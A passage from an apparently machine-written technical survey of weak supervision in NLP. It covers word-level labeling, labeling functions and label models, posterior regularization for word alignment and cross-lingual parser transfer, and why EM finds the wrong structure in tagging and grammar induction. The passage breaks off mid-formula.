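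Labeling words was on average 3.7 times faster than labeling documents, and the resulting classifiers were 1.0 percentage point more accurate at the end. The difference in accuracy was larger early on. For one participant, 30 seconds of labeling IBM and Mac words gave a better classifier than 12 minutes of labeling documents. Another participant's labeled words gave a classifier with 90% accuracy on baseball and hockey after 90 seconds, when the classifier trained on documents was still at about 50%.

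The participants were less selective than the simulated expert. They labeled 96% of the words it accepted, but only 62% of the words they labeled were among those it accepted. Many of the extra words were still moderately relevant, and the classifiers worked well despite them.

The comparison probably overstates the advantage of words. The document classifier used entropy regularization, which rewards confident predictions on unlabeled data, and its accuracy jumped erratically as labels were added. In Mann and McCallum's later experiments, this method often did worse than training on the labeled examples alone. The sample was also small, and Druck and colleagues mention in their 2007 report that several other people could not finish the labeling because they did not know the subjects well enough.

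### Class proportions and sequence labeling

Label regularization helped most when there were very few labels. On a two-class protein structure prediction task, Mann and McCallum reached 57.1% accuracy with two labeled examples and the class proportions. The same classifier without the proportions reached 56.7% with 100 labeled examples. With 1,000 labeled examples, both versions scored 65.4%.

They also trained CRFs on Craigslist apartment adverts and citations, the two kinds of text used in constraint-driven learning. With ten labeled adverts, label regularization raised accuracy from 55.9% to 63.0% when they used accurate label proportions, but only to 57.5% when they estimated the proportions from the same ten adverts. Most of the gain therefore depended on information that the ten labels did not contain. For citations, accurate proportions raised accuracy from 24.9% to 37.3% with one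 labeled example, but lowered it from 72.7% to 72.0% with 100.

In *Generalized Expectation Criteria for Semi-Supervised Learning of Conditional Random Fields*, Mann and McCallum (2008) trained a CRF to label the fields of adverts, using Haghighi and Klein's 33 typical words for those fields. Without any fully labeled adverts, the CRF reached 66.9% accuracy, about 13 points more than Haghighi and Klein's model using only the same words. When both models also linked words that occur in similar contexts, the CRF reached 68.3%, about 3 points less than Haghighi and Klein's model.

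### How accurate the targets need to be

People can often name a word's class without knowing how often the word indicates it. Druck and colleagues gave every labeled word the same target, with 90% for its class or classes, and found that good results didn't require precise targets. Mann and McCallum tested wrong class proportions on named-entity recognition (finding names of people, places and organizations). The largest class made up 84% of the data. Accuracy hardly changed when they set its target to 80%, and fell only slightly at 61%. Inaccurate proportions did more harm on part-of-speech tagging, which had 44 classes.

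Better targets can still help when words are ambiguous. The word "address" in an advert may belong to the address field, but it also occurs in requests such as "please include the address of this rental", which belong to the contact field. Mann and McCallum at first gave each word's main field a target of 99%. Replacing these targets with proportions measured from labeled occurrences raised accuracy from 68.3% to 73.0%.

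Measuring the proportions requires labels, but fewer than labeling whole adverts would. With 257 labeled occurrences of the 33 words, the CRF reached 71% accuracy, while ordinary training needed more than 2,000 labeled words to do as well. For a fixed amount of labeling, rough targets for more words worked better than precise targets for a few. With 1,000 labeled occurrences, accuracy was 72% for 33 words and nearly 76% for 99. These counts exclude the labels used to choose the words.

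### From word targets to labeling functions

A person can also turn "puck" into a labeling function, a small program that returns "hockey" if a message contains the word and otherwise abstains. Unlike a target for an average, a labeling function applies to each message separately. In 2016, Ratner, De Sa and colleagues introduced data programming, which combines many such functions to produce training labels. *Weaker Than You Think*, discussed earlier, tested methods for learning from labels of this kind.

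The functions often disagree, so a label model estimates how reliable each one is and weights its votes accordingly. It can do this without correct labels if the functions make their errors independently. Take three functions that always vote on a two-class task, each equally accurate on both classes. Let aᵢ be twice the accuracy of function i, minus 1, and let cᵢⱼ be the rate at which functions i and j agree minus the rate at which they disagree. Then cᵢⱼ = aᵢaⱼ, and therefore

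a₁² = c₁₂c₁₃ / c₂₃

If the pairs agree 74%, 66% and 62% of the time, the values of c are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. This gives a₁ = 0.8, or an accuracy of 90%, and the other two accuracies are 80% and 70%. But accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement rates, so the method has to assume that the functions are usually better than chance.

It is also an assumption that the functions are independent. Two functions that look for related words may make the same mistakes, and their agreement then makes both seem more accurate than they are. *Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities* (2025) notes that some label models assume independence given the correct label, while others try to model the dependencies.

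### Rules written by language models

Language models can now supply the words and rules. *Label-Centric Knowledge Retrieval for Zero-Shot Text Classification* (2026) prompts a language model with only the class names and a task description to get definitions, keywords and rules for distinguishing similar classes. *TEAMMix* (2026) combines keywords from a language model with words from the documents to choose training examples. *DALL* (2026) combines data programming and language models with active learning, in which the system selects examples for a person to label.

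In *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation*, Lam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured how well such rules work on eleven text classification data sets. In their system, EXPONA, the language model GPT-4.1 writes labeling functions from the task description and class names. EXPONA adds simple classifiers trained on seed labels for about 1.5% of each data set, and uses the same labels to discard inaccurate functions. A label model then combines the remaining functions' votes into labels for training a small neural network.

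The experiments compared EXPONA with two earlier systems that use language models to write rules, and with the same kind of network trained only on the seed labels. The scores are F1 out of 100, weighted by class size.

| Source of training labels | YouTube spam | News topics | Financial sentiment | Chemical–protein relations | Mean of all 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed labels only | 71.3 | 80.5 | 50.4 | 35.5 | 72.7 |
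| DataSculpt | 65.8 | 77.3 | 49.1 | 23.0 | 62.0 |
| ALCHEMIST | 82.3 | 69.3 | 54.4 | 17.8 | 70.4 |
| EXPONA | 87.0 | 82.7 | 61.7 | 36.5 | 76.9 |

On average, training on the seed labels alone worked better than either earlier system. One weakness was that their rules relied on obvious words. An ALCHEMIST rule for restaurant reviews matched phrases such as "great service" and "overpriced". No rule from either system applied to a review complaining that a business had closed to the public while its sign still listed opening hours.

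Letting functions abstain was important for EXPONA. When Lam and colleagues required every function to vote on every example, the score for YouTube spam fell from 87.0 to 78.2. The label model helped less consistently. Replacing it with a majority vote lowered the score for financial sentiment from 60.2 to 56.1, but raised the score for recognizing what users want from a voice assistant from 60.7 to 61.8. A label model that assumes independence scored 49.0 on that task.

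The language model's rules added information beyond the seed labels. In a test on three data sets, Lam and colleagues used only the rules written by GPT-4.1, though they still used the seed labels to discard inaccurate ones. The resulting networks scored 73.9 on film reviews, 57.6 on financial sentiment and 55.5 on voice-assistant requests, compared with 72.4, 50.4 and 53.3 for networks trained on the seed labels alone.

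## Aligning words and transferring parsers: posterior regularization

Word alignment means finding which words in a sentence correspond to which words in its translation. Machine translation systems have used alignments to extract short translated phrases from parallel text. *Learning Tractable Word Alignment Models with Complex Constraints* (Graça, Ganchev and Taskar, 2010) studies an HMM that produces, for example, a French sentence from an English one. For each French word, the model chooses a position in the English sentence and then generates the French word as a translation of the English word at that position. For French words without an English counterpart, it can choose a null word. The positions are the latent variables, like the tags in a tagging HMM.

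When trained with EM on Canadian parliamentary proceedings, this model made a systematic error, aligning each rare word in one language to four or five words in the other. In the phrase "instead of causing an internal schism", it linked "schism" to several French words besides its translation, "rupture".

This error increases the likelihood. The translation probabilities of each English word must sum to 1. A common word's probabilities are spread over all its translations in thousands of sentences, while a rare word can have large probabilities for any French words in its few sentences. Suppose "schism" occurs once, and the French sentence contains its translation and three words whose correct English partners produce them only 1% of the time. Ignoring the probabilities of the positions, the correct alignment has a probability of 1 × 0.01³, or 0.000001. If "schism" instead produces all four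 French words with a probability of 0.25 each, the result is 0.25⁴, or about 0.004, nearly 4,000 times higher.

The obvious remedy is to require that each word align to at most one other. In hand-aligned text for six pairs of European languages, Graça and colleagues found that 86% to 98% of the links were one-to-one. The HMM cannot represent this rule because each aligned position depends only on the previous one. Adding the rule to the model would require summing over all one-to-one matchings, for which no efficient algorithm is known. Posterior regularization leaves the model unchanged and applies the rule to expected values during training.

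### The allowed distributions

Let X be the text, Y the latent variables and θ the model's parameters. Ganchev and colleagues describe the constraint by the set of distributions that satisfy it:

Q = { q(Y) : E_q[φ(X, Y)] ≤ b }

Here φ contains the constraint features and b their bounds. For alignment, there is one feature for each English word, which counts the French words aligned to it, and each bound is 1. A requirement of "at least" fits the same form after a change of sign. Training then maximizes

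J(θ) = L(θ) − min KL(q ‖ p_θ(Y | X)), with the minimum over q in Q

where L(θ) is the log-likelihood. The second term measures how far the model's posterior is from the nearest allowed distribution, and it is zero if the posterior is itself allowed. The model can therefore violate the constraint a little if this raises the likelihood enough, which suits a rule with exceptions.

To find the nearest allowed distribution for one constraint, introduce a multiplier λ ≥ 0 for the bound and another, γ, to make the probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to q(Y) to zero gives

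log q(Y) + 1 − log p(Y | X) + λφ(X, Y) + γ = 0

and therefore

q\*(Y) = p(Y | X) exp(−λφ(X, Y)) / Z(λ)

where Z(λ) is the sum that normalizes the distribution. Only λ is still unknown. Substituting q\* into the original problem gives its dual, which is to choose λ ≥ 0 to maximize

−bλ − log Z(λ)

The slope of this function is E_q[φ] − b, so λ should grow while the expected value exceeds the bound. If the posterior already meets the bound, λ is zero and q\* is the posterior itself. With several constraints, each has its own λ. The dual is much easier to solve than the original problem because it has one unknown per constraint instead of one per possible labeling, and the number of labelings grows exponentially with sentence length.

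If three words have independent probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 of being verbs, the expected number of verbs is 0.6, but the constraint requires it to be at least 1. In this case φ is minus the number of verbs and b is −1, so the projection multiplies the probability of a labeling by exp(λ) for every verb in it. This multiplies each word's odds of being a verb by the same factor, and a factor of about 2.08 raises the expected number to 1.

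| Word | Original probability | Original odds | New odds | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| Third | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.89 | 0.47 |

An individual labeling can still have no verb. The projection lowers the probability of this from 50% to 28%, while a hard constraint would reduce it to zero. The projection also keeps the words' labels independent, whereas a hard constraint would make them depend on one another. The hard constraint would change the distribution more, with a KL divergence of 0.70 instead of 0.15.

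The same holds for larger models. If φ is a sum of terms that each involve only variables the model already connects, q\* has the same structure as the model. For an HMM, the projection only rescales some probabilities, and the usual algorithm still computes the posteriors.

### Why the objective never falls

Posterior regularization trains the model with a modified form of EM. Define

F(q, θ) = L(θ) − KL(q ‖ p_θ(Y | X))

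so that J(θ) is the largest value of F for any q in Q. Each round has two steps:

- E-step: keep θₜ fixed and choose the q in Q that maximizes F. This is the projection just described.
- M-step: keep q fixed and choose the θ that maximizes F. As in ordinary EM, this means re-estimating the probabilities from fractional counts, which now come from q.

It follows that

J(θₜ₊₁) ≥ F(qₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁) ≥ F(qₜ₊₁, θₜ) = J(θₜ)

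The first inequality holds because J uses the best q for the new parameters, the second because the M-step cannot lower F, and the equality because the E-step found the best q for θₜ. The objective therefore never falls, although training can still stop at a local maximum.

The constraint affects the parameters but is not part of the model, so the trained model may violate it on new text. If the constraint also makes sense for new text, one can apply the projection again at test time.

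### What the constraint leaves undetermined

For a discriminative model such as a CRF, L(θ) contains only labeled data and a prior on the weights. Without either, L(θ) is zero and the objective is minus the distance to Q. Ganchev and colleagues point out that every model whose posterior lies in Q is then optimal. In the three-word example, a model that is certain the first word is the only verb scores the same as one that labels all three words as verbs. A prior can break the tie, for example by favoring small weights, but it won't necessarily favor the correct model.

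In a generative model, the likelihood of the text also helps select among the posteriors that the constraint allows. This is essential in word alignment because the one-to-one rule permits many useless alignments, such as matching the first English word to the first French word, the second to the second, and so on. Likelihood rules out most of these because a word and its translation tend to occur in the same sentence pairs. The constraint in turn corrects how the model aligns rare words, for which likelihood favors the wrong answer.

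### Results for word alignment

Graça and colleagues also tested a symmetry constraint. They trained one model to produce French from English and another to produce English from French, and required both to give each link the same expected probability. The first model gives each French word at most one English partner, and the second gives each English word at most one French partner, so making them agree implies the one-to-one rule in expectation.

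The constraints changed the alignments substantially. In the table, agreement is the number of links both models predict divided by the number at least one predicts.

| | English–French | English–Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one links, ordinary EM | 78% | 84.7% |
| One-to-one links, one-to-one constraint | 97.3% | 95.8% |
| One-to-one links, hand alignments | 98.1% | 90.8% |
| Agreement, ordinary EM | 48% | 48% |
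| Agreement, symmetry constraint | 89.9% | 94.2% |

Graça and colleagues compared the models' precision, the share of predicted links that are correct, at the same recall as IBM Model 4, a more complex model that is harder to train. Recall is the share of correct links that a model finds. On average over six language pairs in both directions, the one-to-one constraint improved the HMM's precision by 11% and the symmetry constraint improved it by 14%, in relative terms. IBM Model 4 was 10% more precise than the unconstrained HMM, and the constrained HMMs beat it in nine of the 12 cases. For rare words, precision rose by up to 50 percentage points, with a slight loss of recall.

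Ganchev and colleagues found that training with the one-to-one constraint worked better than adding it only at test time to a model trained with ordinary EM. For citation fields, applying the rules at test time had helped more than training with them. The one-to-one constraint helped in training partly because it made the translation probabilities more concentrated. Their average entropy, which measures how widely each word spreads its probability over possible translations, fell from between 2.0 and 2.6 bits to 0.6 bits. Once rare words no longer aligned with unrelated French words, common words could align with their correct translations. The symmetry constraint had more effect at test time.

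The constraints also caused errors where several words should align with one. In one sentence, ordinary EM aligned "met" with "séance est ouverte", although "séance" should align with "house". Both constraints corrected the alignment of "house" but lost the correct link between "met" and "est ouverte". The English–Portuguese figures suggest the same problem, since the constrained alignments were one-to-one more often than the hand alignments were.

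Better alignments did not reliably produce better translations. In a full French-to-English system, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100, was 35.9 with the ordinary HMM, 36.0 with the one-to-one constraint and 35.5 with the symmetry constraint. Accurate projections were also slow to compute. In a test of the symmetry constraint with 10,000 sentence pairs, a stricter stopping rule for the projection raised the area under the precision–recall curve from 70% to 85% but increased training time from 14 minutes to more than four hours.

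Training used no hand-aligned sentences, but a small hand-aligned development set determined when to stop, for both ordinary EM and the constrained versions.

### Transferring a parser to another language

Alignments can also carry grammatical information from one language to another. A dependency parse links every word except the root to its parent, the word it depends on. In "dogs bark", the parent of "dogs" is "bark". If the Spanish translation is "los perros ladran" and the alignment links "dogs" to "perros" and "bark" to "ladran", the English parse suggests that "ladran" is the parent of "perros". The article "los" has no English counterpart here, so the English parse provides no parent for it.

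Ganchev and colleagues trained parsers for Bulgarian and Spanish from such projected edges. They required the new parser's parse of each sentence to include, in expectation, at least 90% of the projected edges. They didn't require all of them because the English parses and the alignments contain errors and the languages differ in structure. If a sentence has ten projected edges, their probabilities must sum to at least 9, but the constraint doesn't specify which edges get lower probabilities.

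They chose the 90% threshold without using parsed sentences in the new language. They split the parallel text in two, trained parsers with different thresholds on one half, and kept the threshold whose parser preserved the most projected edges in the other half.

A baseline randomly completed the projected edges into a full tree and trained on the result as if it were labeled. The table gives the percentage of words assigned the correct parent in test sentences of up to ten words, after training on 10,000 sentences. The generative parser is the dependency model with valence, and the discriminative parser scores possible edges given the words and their tags.

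| Parser and training | Bulgarian | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Generative, no projected edges (best result) | 55.4 | 41.7 |
| Generative, random completion | 66.5 | 68.2 |
| Generative, 90% constraint | 67.8 | 69.5 |
| Discriminative, random completion | 63.8 | 67.6 |
| Discriminative, 90% constraint | 66.9 | 70.6 |

Most of the generative parser's improvement came from the projected edges, which the baseline also used. Treating these edges as a constraint instead of as labels added 1.3 points in both languages for the generative parser, and about 3 points for the discriminative parser.

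The constraint also made the generative parser less dependent on its starting point. Without projected edges, changing the initial parameters or the training sample drastically changed the result. With them, the parser learned the structure of the new language even when all its parameters started equal. The 90% rule does not directly determine the parents of unaligned words such as "los", but the parser can apply patterns from other words and sentences.

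The method needed no hand-parsed Bulgarian or Spanish sentences for training, but it did need labels from another language and another task. The English parser was trained on the Penn Treebank, a large hand-parsed corpus, and the Bulgarian part-of-speech tags came from a tagger trained on labeled text.

### Agreement between two views

The symmetry constraint is one case of a more general idea, that two models with different information about the same example should give the same answer. Ganchev and colleagues applied this idea to noun-phrase chunking, which marks the noun phrases in a sentence. One CRF used the current word and its part-of-speech tag, and the other used the neighboring words and their tags.

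If the two models give distributions p₁ and p₂ over the labels, the projection replaces both with

q(y) ∝ √(p₁(y) p₂(y))

If there are two possible labels, and one model gives the first label a probability of 0.9 while the other gives it 0.5, the odds are 9 and 1. The geometric mean of these odds is 3, so the shared probability is 0.75.

Two models can agree perfectly by giving every word the same label, so the method also needs labeled examples. The table compares the F1 scores (out of 100) of the two-view method and a single CRF trained only on the labeled sentences.

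| Labeled sentences | Single CRF | Two views with agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73.2 | 78.2 |
| 20 | 79.4 | 84.2 |
| 50 | 86.3 | 86.9 |
| 100 | 88.5 | 88.9 |
| 200 | 89.6 | 89.6 |
| 500 | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| 1,000 | 91.6 | 91.1 |

Agreement raised the score substantially with 10 or 20 labeled sentences but lowered it with 500 or more. The method assumes that each view alone is enough for a good prediction. The score probably fell because this assumption is only roughly true, and with many labels the single CRF can learn how to combine a word with its context.

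On another task, classifying names as people, places and so on, Ganchev and colleagues checked whether the gain came just from averaging two models. With 500 labeled examples, a single classifier scored 74.0. Combining two classifiers trained separately on different views of the data gave 74.4, and training them to agree on unlabeled data gave 76.4, so most of the gain came from the agreement training.

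Language-model training now uses a similar idea. The training framework in *DE-Venus* (2026) includes Co-rewarding, which compares a model's answers to a question and to a rewritten version of it. When both versions support the same answer, the framework can use that answer as a temporary substitute for the correct one.

### Four versions of one problem

Posterior regularization, generalized expectation and constraint-driven learning (CODL) all approximate the same problem, which *Learning From Measurements in Exponential Families* (Liang, Jordan and Klein, 2009) stated in Bayesian terms. The paper treats every piece of supervision as a possibly noisy measurement of the hidden labels. One measurement might be the label of a single example, and another might be how many messages containing "puck" are about hockey. The exact method considers every possible labeling of the data and weights it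 by how well it explains the measurements. This usually takes too much computation, because a measurement that covers many examples makes all their labels depend on one another.

Ganchev and colleagues showed how the other methods simplify this calculation. N(b; v) is the probability of measuring b when the true value is v. The table gives the term that each method adds to the log-likelihood. The last column shows the verb probabilities that each method would use to retrain the model in the three-word example, with "at least one verb" as an exact requirement.

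| Method | Added term | Verb probabilities for retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian measurements | log E_p[N(b; φ)] | 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 |
| Generalized expectation | log N(b; E_p[φ]) | none |
| Posterior regularization | maximum over q of log N(b; E_q[φ]) − KL(q ‖ p) | 0.19, 0.34, 0.47 |
| CODL with one labeling | maximum over Y of log N(b; φ(Y)) + log p(Y) | 0, 0, 1 |

The exact method excludes the labeling without a verb and keeps the relative probabilities of the others. Generalized expectation constrains only the average and adjusts the model's weights directly, which requires the covariances described earlier. Posterior regularization avoids computing the covariances by introducing a separate distribution q. CODL chooses the most probable labeling with a verb and trains on it as if it were certain.

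CODL also differs in requiring someone to set the penalty for breaking each rule or estimate it from labels. In posterior regularization, a person specifies the bound instead, and solving the dual problem gives the corresponding λ.

*Alternating Projections for Learning with Expectation Constraints* uses the principle of maximum entropy to derive the same objective as posterior regularization. The E-step corresponds to an information projection and the M-step to a moment projection. On Craigslist apartment adverts without labels, alternating projections reached 61.2% accuracy with the typical-word targets, compared with 66.6% for generalized expectation. But alternating projections needs less computation, which makes additional constraints practical. Adding the expectation that 90% of words have the same label as the next word raised its accuracy to 68.1%. With generalized expectation, this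 constraint would have taken time proportional to ns⁴ for n words and s labels, instead of ns².

It is less clear whether a closer approximation gives a more accurate model. With 20 labeled citations, alternating projections reached 85.1% and CODL 79.4%, but alternating projections used a CRF with richer features, which reached 79.8% from the labels alone. Unlabeled data and rules added 5.3 points to this CRF and 9.3 to Chang and colleagues' HMM. CODL's 79.4% was also measured without rules at test time. With them, it reached 86.1%.

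Liang and colleagues got similarly mixed results on the adverts. Their method combined labeled adverts with the usual label of each of 33 typical words. After two approximations, it optimizes nearly the same objective as posterior regularization.

| Labeled adverts | CODL | Generalized expectation | Measurements, labels only | Measurements, labels and words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74.7 | 74.6 | 67.7 | 71.4 |
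| 25 | 78.5 | 77.2 | 75.6 | 76.5 |
| 100 | 81.7 | 80.5 | 81.5 | 82.5 |

CODL was the most accurate with 10 or 25 labeled adverts, although it is the crudest approximation. The choice of rules and features may matter more than the approximation. The word information also contained more supervision than the first two rows suggest, because Liang and colleagues used all 100 labeled adverts to measure how often each word had its usual label.

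Treating labels and constraints as measurements also lets us ask which would be more useful to collect next. Liang and colleagues estimate the expected gain in accuracy from each candidate, minus the cost of collecting it. For part-of-speech tagging, they used a rule that needed less computation and asked about the words whose tags were most uncertain. This worked better than choosing words at random, while asking about the most frequent words worked worse.

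### Neural networks and language models

Imposing a constraint on a separate distribution also works with neural networks. In *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules* (2016), each training step constructs a "teacher" distribution that stays close to the network's predictions while satisfying logical rules in expectation, then trains the network to imitate it. Each rule's confidence determines its influence, and a direct formula for the teacher keeps the extra computation small. *A Roadmap to Domain Knowledge Integration in Machine Learning* (2022) notes that the teacher and student develop together, unlike in the usual way of training one network to imitate another.

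The exponential formula for q\* also appears in work on language models. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) uses the general result that exponential reweighting is the smallest change, in KL divergence, that gives an average a chosen value. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) reweights a language model's possible responses by their estimated risk and sets a single parameter to keep the risk at a target level.

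In *Latent Principle Discovery for Language Model Self-Improvement*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2025) adapted the modified EM algorithm. Their latent variable is a short written principle, such as "directness", that helps a language model improve its first response to a prompt. In the E-step, the model sees a reference response, proposes principles and uses them to revise its own response. The algorithm keeps revisions that are more similar to the reference, and the M-step trains the model on them.

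This process produces thousands of principles, so Ramji and colleagues add the constraint that only one representative of each group of similar principles may have nonzero probability. Solving for the multipliers would take too much computation with a large network, so they instead cluster the principles and replace each one with the representative of its cluster.

After four rounds, the constraint had little effect on the quality of the responses. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares models' responses to the same instructions.

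| Model | Before training | Without the constraint | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.9 | 33.4 | 34.9 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 30.2 | 38.4 | 38.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.4 | 40.2 | 39.9 |

The main benefit was a shorter list of principles for people to read. By the fourth round, the list was about half its first-round length or less. The constraint did not replace labels in this case, because every training prompt came with a reference response.

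## Part-of-speech tags and grammars: when likelihood found the wrong structure

In word alignment, maximizing likelihood worked well for common words, and the constraint mainly corrected errors on rare ones. Maximizing likelihood works less well in part-of-speech induction and grammar induction, where a program must recover the word classes or parse trees that linguists would assign, using only unlabeled text. Researchers score the result against hand-annotated text such as the Penn Treebank.

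*Tagging English Text with a Probabilistic Model* (Merialdo, 1994) tested whether unlabeled text improves a tagger that has already learned from labels. The tagger was an HMM in which each tag depends on the two tags before it. Merialdo estimated its probabilities from hand-tagged news sentences, then ran EM on about a million words without their tags. A dictionary limited each word to the tags it had somewhere in the hand-tagged text. The table gives the percentage of words tagged correctly in 2,000 test sentences.

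| Hand-tagged sentences for the starting model | Before EM | After 1 round | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.0 | 80.5 | 86.6 |
| 100 | 90.0 | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| 2,000 | 95.4 | 95.8 | 94.4 |
| 5,000 | 96.2 | 96.3 | 94.8 |
| 20,000 | 96.9 | 96.7 | 95.2 |
| 40,186 (all) | 97.0 | 96.8 | 95.2 |

EM improved the weak starting models but made the good ones worse. Ten rounds increased the best starting model's errors from 1,365 to 2,183, even though no round of EM can lower the likelihood of the training text. *Does Baum-Welch Re-estimation Help Taggers?* (Baum-Welch is the version of EM used for HMMs) reports three patterns of change in accuracy, and in two of them EM eventually makes the tagging worse.

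The dictionary is a hard constraint, and it explains why a model with no other knowledge starts at 77%. Almost half the words in the text have only one possible tag. Merialdo built the dictionary from the annotation of the training and test sentences, so it also contains information from labels.

Merialdo tried two further constraints on the best starting model. One kept the tag probabilities of the 1,000 most frequent words at their hand-tagged values, which left accuracy at 96.1% after ten rounds instead of 95.2%. The other kept the overall proportion of each tag fixed, which gave 95.3% instead of 95.2% in a simpler HMM. Both constraints slowed the decline in accuracy but didn't stop it. Merialdo advised checking accuracy on held-out tagged text after each round and stopping when it falls, which uses labels for tuning.

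### Scoring classes that have no names

Johnson (2007), in *Why doesn’t EM find good HMM POS-taggers?*, removed the dictionary and trained HMMs on the words of the Penn Treebank alone. Without a dictionary, nothing connects a hidden state to the name of a tag, so the scoring has to match states to tags. There are two common ways to do this:

- Many-to-one scoring gives each state the tag it most often coincides with. Several states can have the same tag.
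- One-to-one scoring uses each tag for at most one state. Words in any state left without a tag count as wrong.

Suppose a text has 60 nouns and 40 verbs. The table shows how three models would score.

| Model | Many-to-one | One-to-one |
|---|---|---|
| One state for all 100 words | 60% | 60% |
| Two states with 30 nouns each, two with 20 verbs each | 100% | 50% |
| A separate state for every word in the text | 100% | 2% |

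Many-to-one scoring gives a perfect score to a model that puts every token in its own state. One-to-one scoring can rank a model that puts every token in the same state above one that never confuses a noun with a verb. Both methods use the correct tags to name the states, so a high score does not mean that the states could be matched to tags without them.

Johnson's results depended on the choice of score. The sparse prior in the table favors HMMs in which each state produces few different words.

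| Training | States | Many-to-one | One-to-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 50 | 62% | 40% |
| EM | 25 | 56% | 46% |
| EM | 10 | 43% | 41% |
| Sparse prior | 50 | 50% | 47% |

EM assigned roughly the same number of words to each state, but six tags account for more than 55% of the words in the treebank. Several states therefore corresponded to one common tag, which lowered only the one-to-one score. Halving the number of states raised that score almost as much as the prior did, but it meant giving up on rare tags.

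The results also varied with the random starting point, from 38% to 45% one-to-one accuracy over ten runs of EM. Accuracy often fell in the first few rounds and rose again after about 100. Merialdo ran only ten rounds, so his results may not show where EM would have ended, although Johnson's models started from random values instead of labeled text.

### The dependency model with valence

For parse trees, much of the research builds on the dependency model with valence, or DMV, which Klein and Manning introduced in *Corpus-Based Induction of Syntactic Structure* (2004). Valence refers to how many dependents a word takes. The model generates a sentence's tags from the root down:

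1. Choose the tag of the root.
2. On each side of a word, decide whether to stop or to add a dependent. The probability of stopping depends on the word's tag, the side, and whether the word already has a dependent there.
3. If the decision is to continue, choose the dependent's tag given the parent's tag and the side, and return to step 2.
4. Treat each new dependent in the same way.

For "dogs bark", with the verb V as the root and the noun N as its left dependent, the probability of the tree is

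root(V) · (1 − stop(V, left, 0)) · child(N | V, left) · stop(V, left, 1) · stop(V, right, 0) · stop(N, left, 0) · stop(N, right, 0)

where the last number in each stop term is 0 if the word has no dependent on that side yet and 1 if it does.

The usual experiments give the model the correct tags, so the parser is unsupervised only in that it is trained without parse trees. *Posterior Sparsity in Unsupervised Dependency Parsing* (Gillenwater, Ganchev and colleagues, 2011) cites earlier findings that the DMV becomes much less accurate with automatically induced tags.

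EM also needs a suitable starting point. Klein and Manning's initializer makes the probability that one word depends on another inversely proportional to the distance between them. Spitkovsky, Alshawi and colleagues (2010) compared a variant of this initializer with a uniform start in *Viterbi Training Improves Unsupervised Dependency Parsing*. With the variant, EM found the correct parent for up to 44.3% of words in sentences of up to 40 words. With the uniform start, it never did well, whatever the length of the training sentences. The preference for nearby parents is linguistic knowledge, though it appears only in the starting values, not in the training objective.

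### Four sources of error

Liang and Klein (2008), in *Analyzing the Errors of Unsupervised Learning*, divide the gap between a learned model and the true structure of sentences into four parts:

- Approximation error remains even if training finds the best of the models with the highest likelihood on unlimited text, because the true structures do not maximize likelihood.
- Identifiability error arises when several models have the same, highest likelihood but assign different structures. Likelihood then cannot choose between them.
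- Estimation error comes from having a limited sample of text.
- Optimization error comes from EM stopping at a local maximum.

More text reduces estimation error, and Liang and Klein found that it can also reduce optimization error. They fitted models to the treebank's annotation, generated artificial sentences from those models, and trained new models on the sentences without their structures. With enough sentences, EM from a nearly uniform start reached about 90% accuracy for the HMM and 85% for the DMV, close to its accuracy from a start based on the correct structures. Likelihood was therefore enough to recover most of the structure when the text came from the model.

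No amount of text removes identifiability error. Swapping the names of two HMM states is harmless, but other cases change the structure itself. Liang and Klein's example is a probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG), which builds sentences from nested phrases using rules with probabilities. If the text comes from an HMM, a PCFG can fit it equally well with trees that always branch to the left or always to the right. A constraint removes this error if it excludes every equally well-fitting model except the correct one. In *Identifiability and Unmixing of Latent Parse Trees*, Hsu, Kakade and Liang (2012) developed a numerical test for whether a parsing model is identifiable and applied it to several standard models.

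A constraint can also reduce approximation error, by changing which model has the best score. To isolate this error, Liang and Klein started EM from parameters estimated from the correct trees or tags. For the HMM, the PCFG and the DMV, accuracy fell as likelihood rose. EM made the structures more regular than the correct ones. Linguists had tagged words such as "stock-index" sometimes as nouns and sometimes as adjectives, and EM moved them toward adjectives. A state that had contained only the symbol "#" came to include many words such as "Oct." and "Chapter", because they, like "#", come before numbers.

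We can calculate the DMV's bias for a text in which every sentence consists of a determiner, an adjective and a noun, as in "the old dog". In the correct tree, the noun is the parent of both other words, so the DMV must choose between two possible dependents twice, with probability 1/2 each time. After the noun has one dependent, the model must also continue once and then stop. Because it makes both decisions under the same conditions, their combined probability is at most 1/2 × 1/2. All the other choices can have probability 1, so the sentence has a probability of at most 1/16. If the determiner instead depends on the adjective, and the adjective on the noun, every choice can have probability 1, which makes each sentence at least 16 times as likely under the wrong tree.

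On real text, this bias reduced the variance in the number of dependents per noun from 1.38 to 0.41. Spitkovsky and colleagues found that EM lowered the accuracy of a DMV fitted to correct trees by up to 19.1 points. Viterbi EM, or hard EM, lowered accuracy by at most a few points, even though it only approximates ordinary EM.

Spitkovsky and colleagues also constructed a case in which the model with the highest likelihood is not the most accurate, even when the training data includes the correct trees. Every sentence has three identical words. In half the sentences each word depends on the one before it, and in the other half on the one after it. The DMV generates left and right dependents independently, so the best fit makes five different trees equally likely and has an expected accuracy of 40%. A model that allows only one direction gives half the training trees a probability of zero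 but is right 50% of the time, and more data would not change either accuracy.

### Limiting the number of tags per word

EM tends to let most tags generate any given word some of the time, but real words have few tags. "Run" can be a noun or a verb, but not a determiner. Ganchev and colleagues turned this observation into a penalty within posterior regularization. For each word w and tag t, they take the highest probability that any occurrence of the word has that tag, and they add up these maxima:

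σ Σ_w Σ_t maxᵢ q(yᵢ = t)

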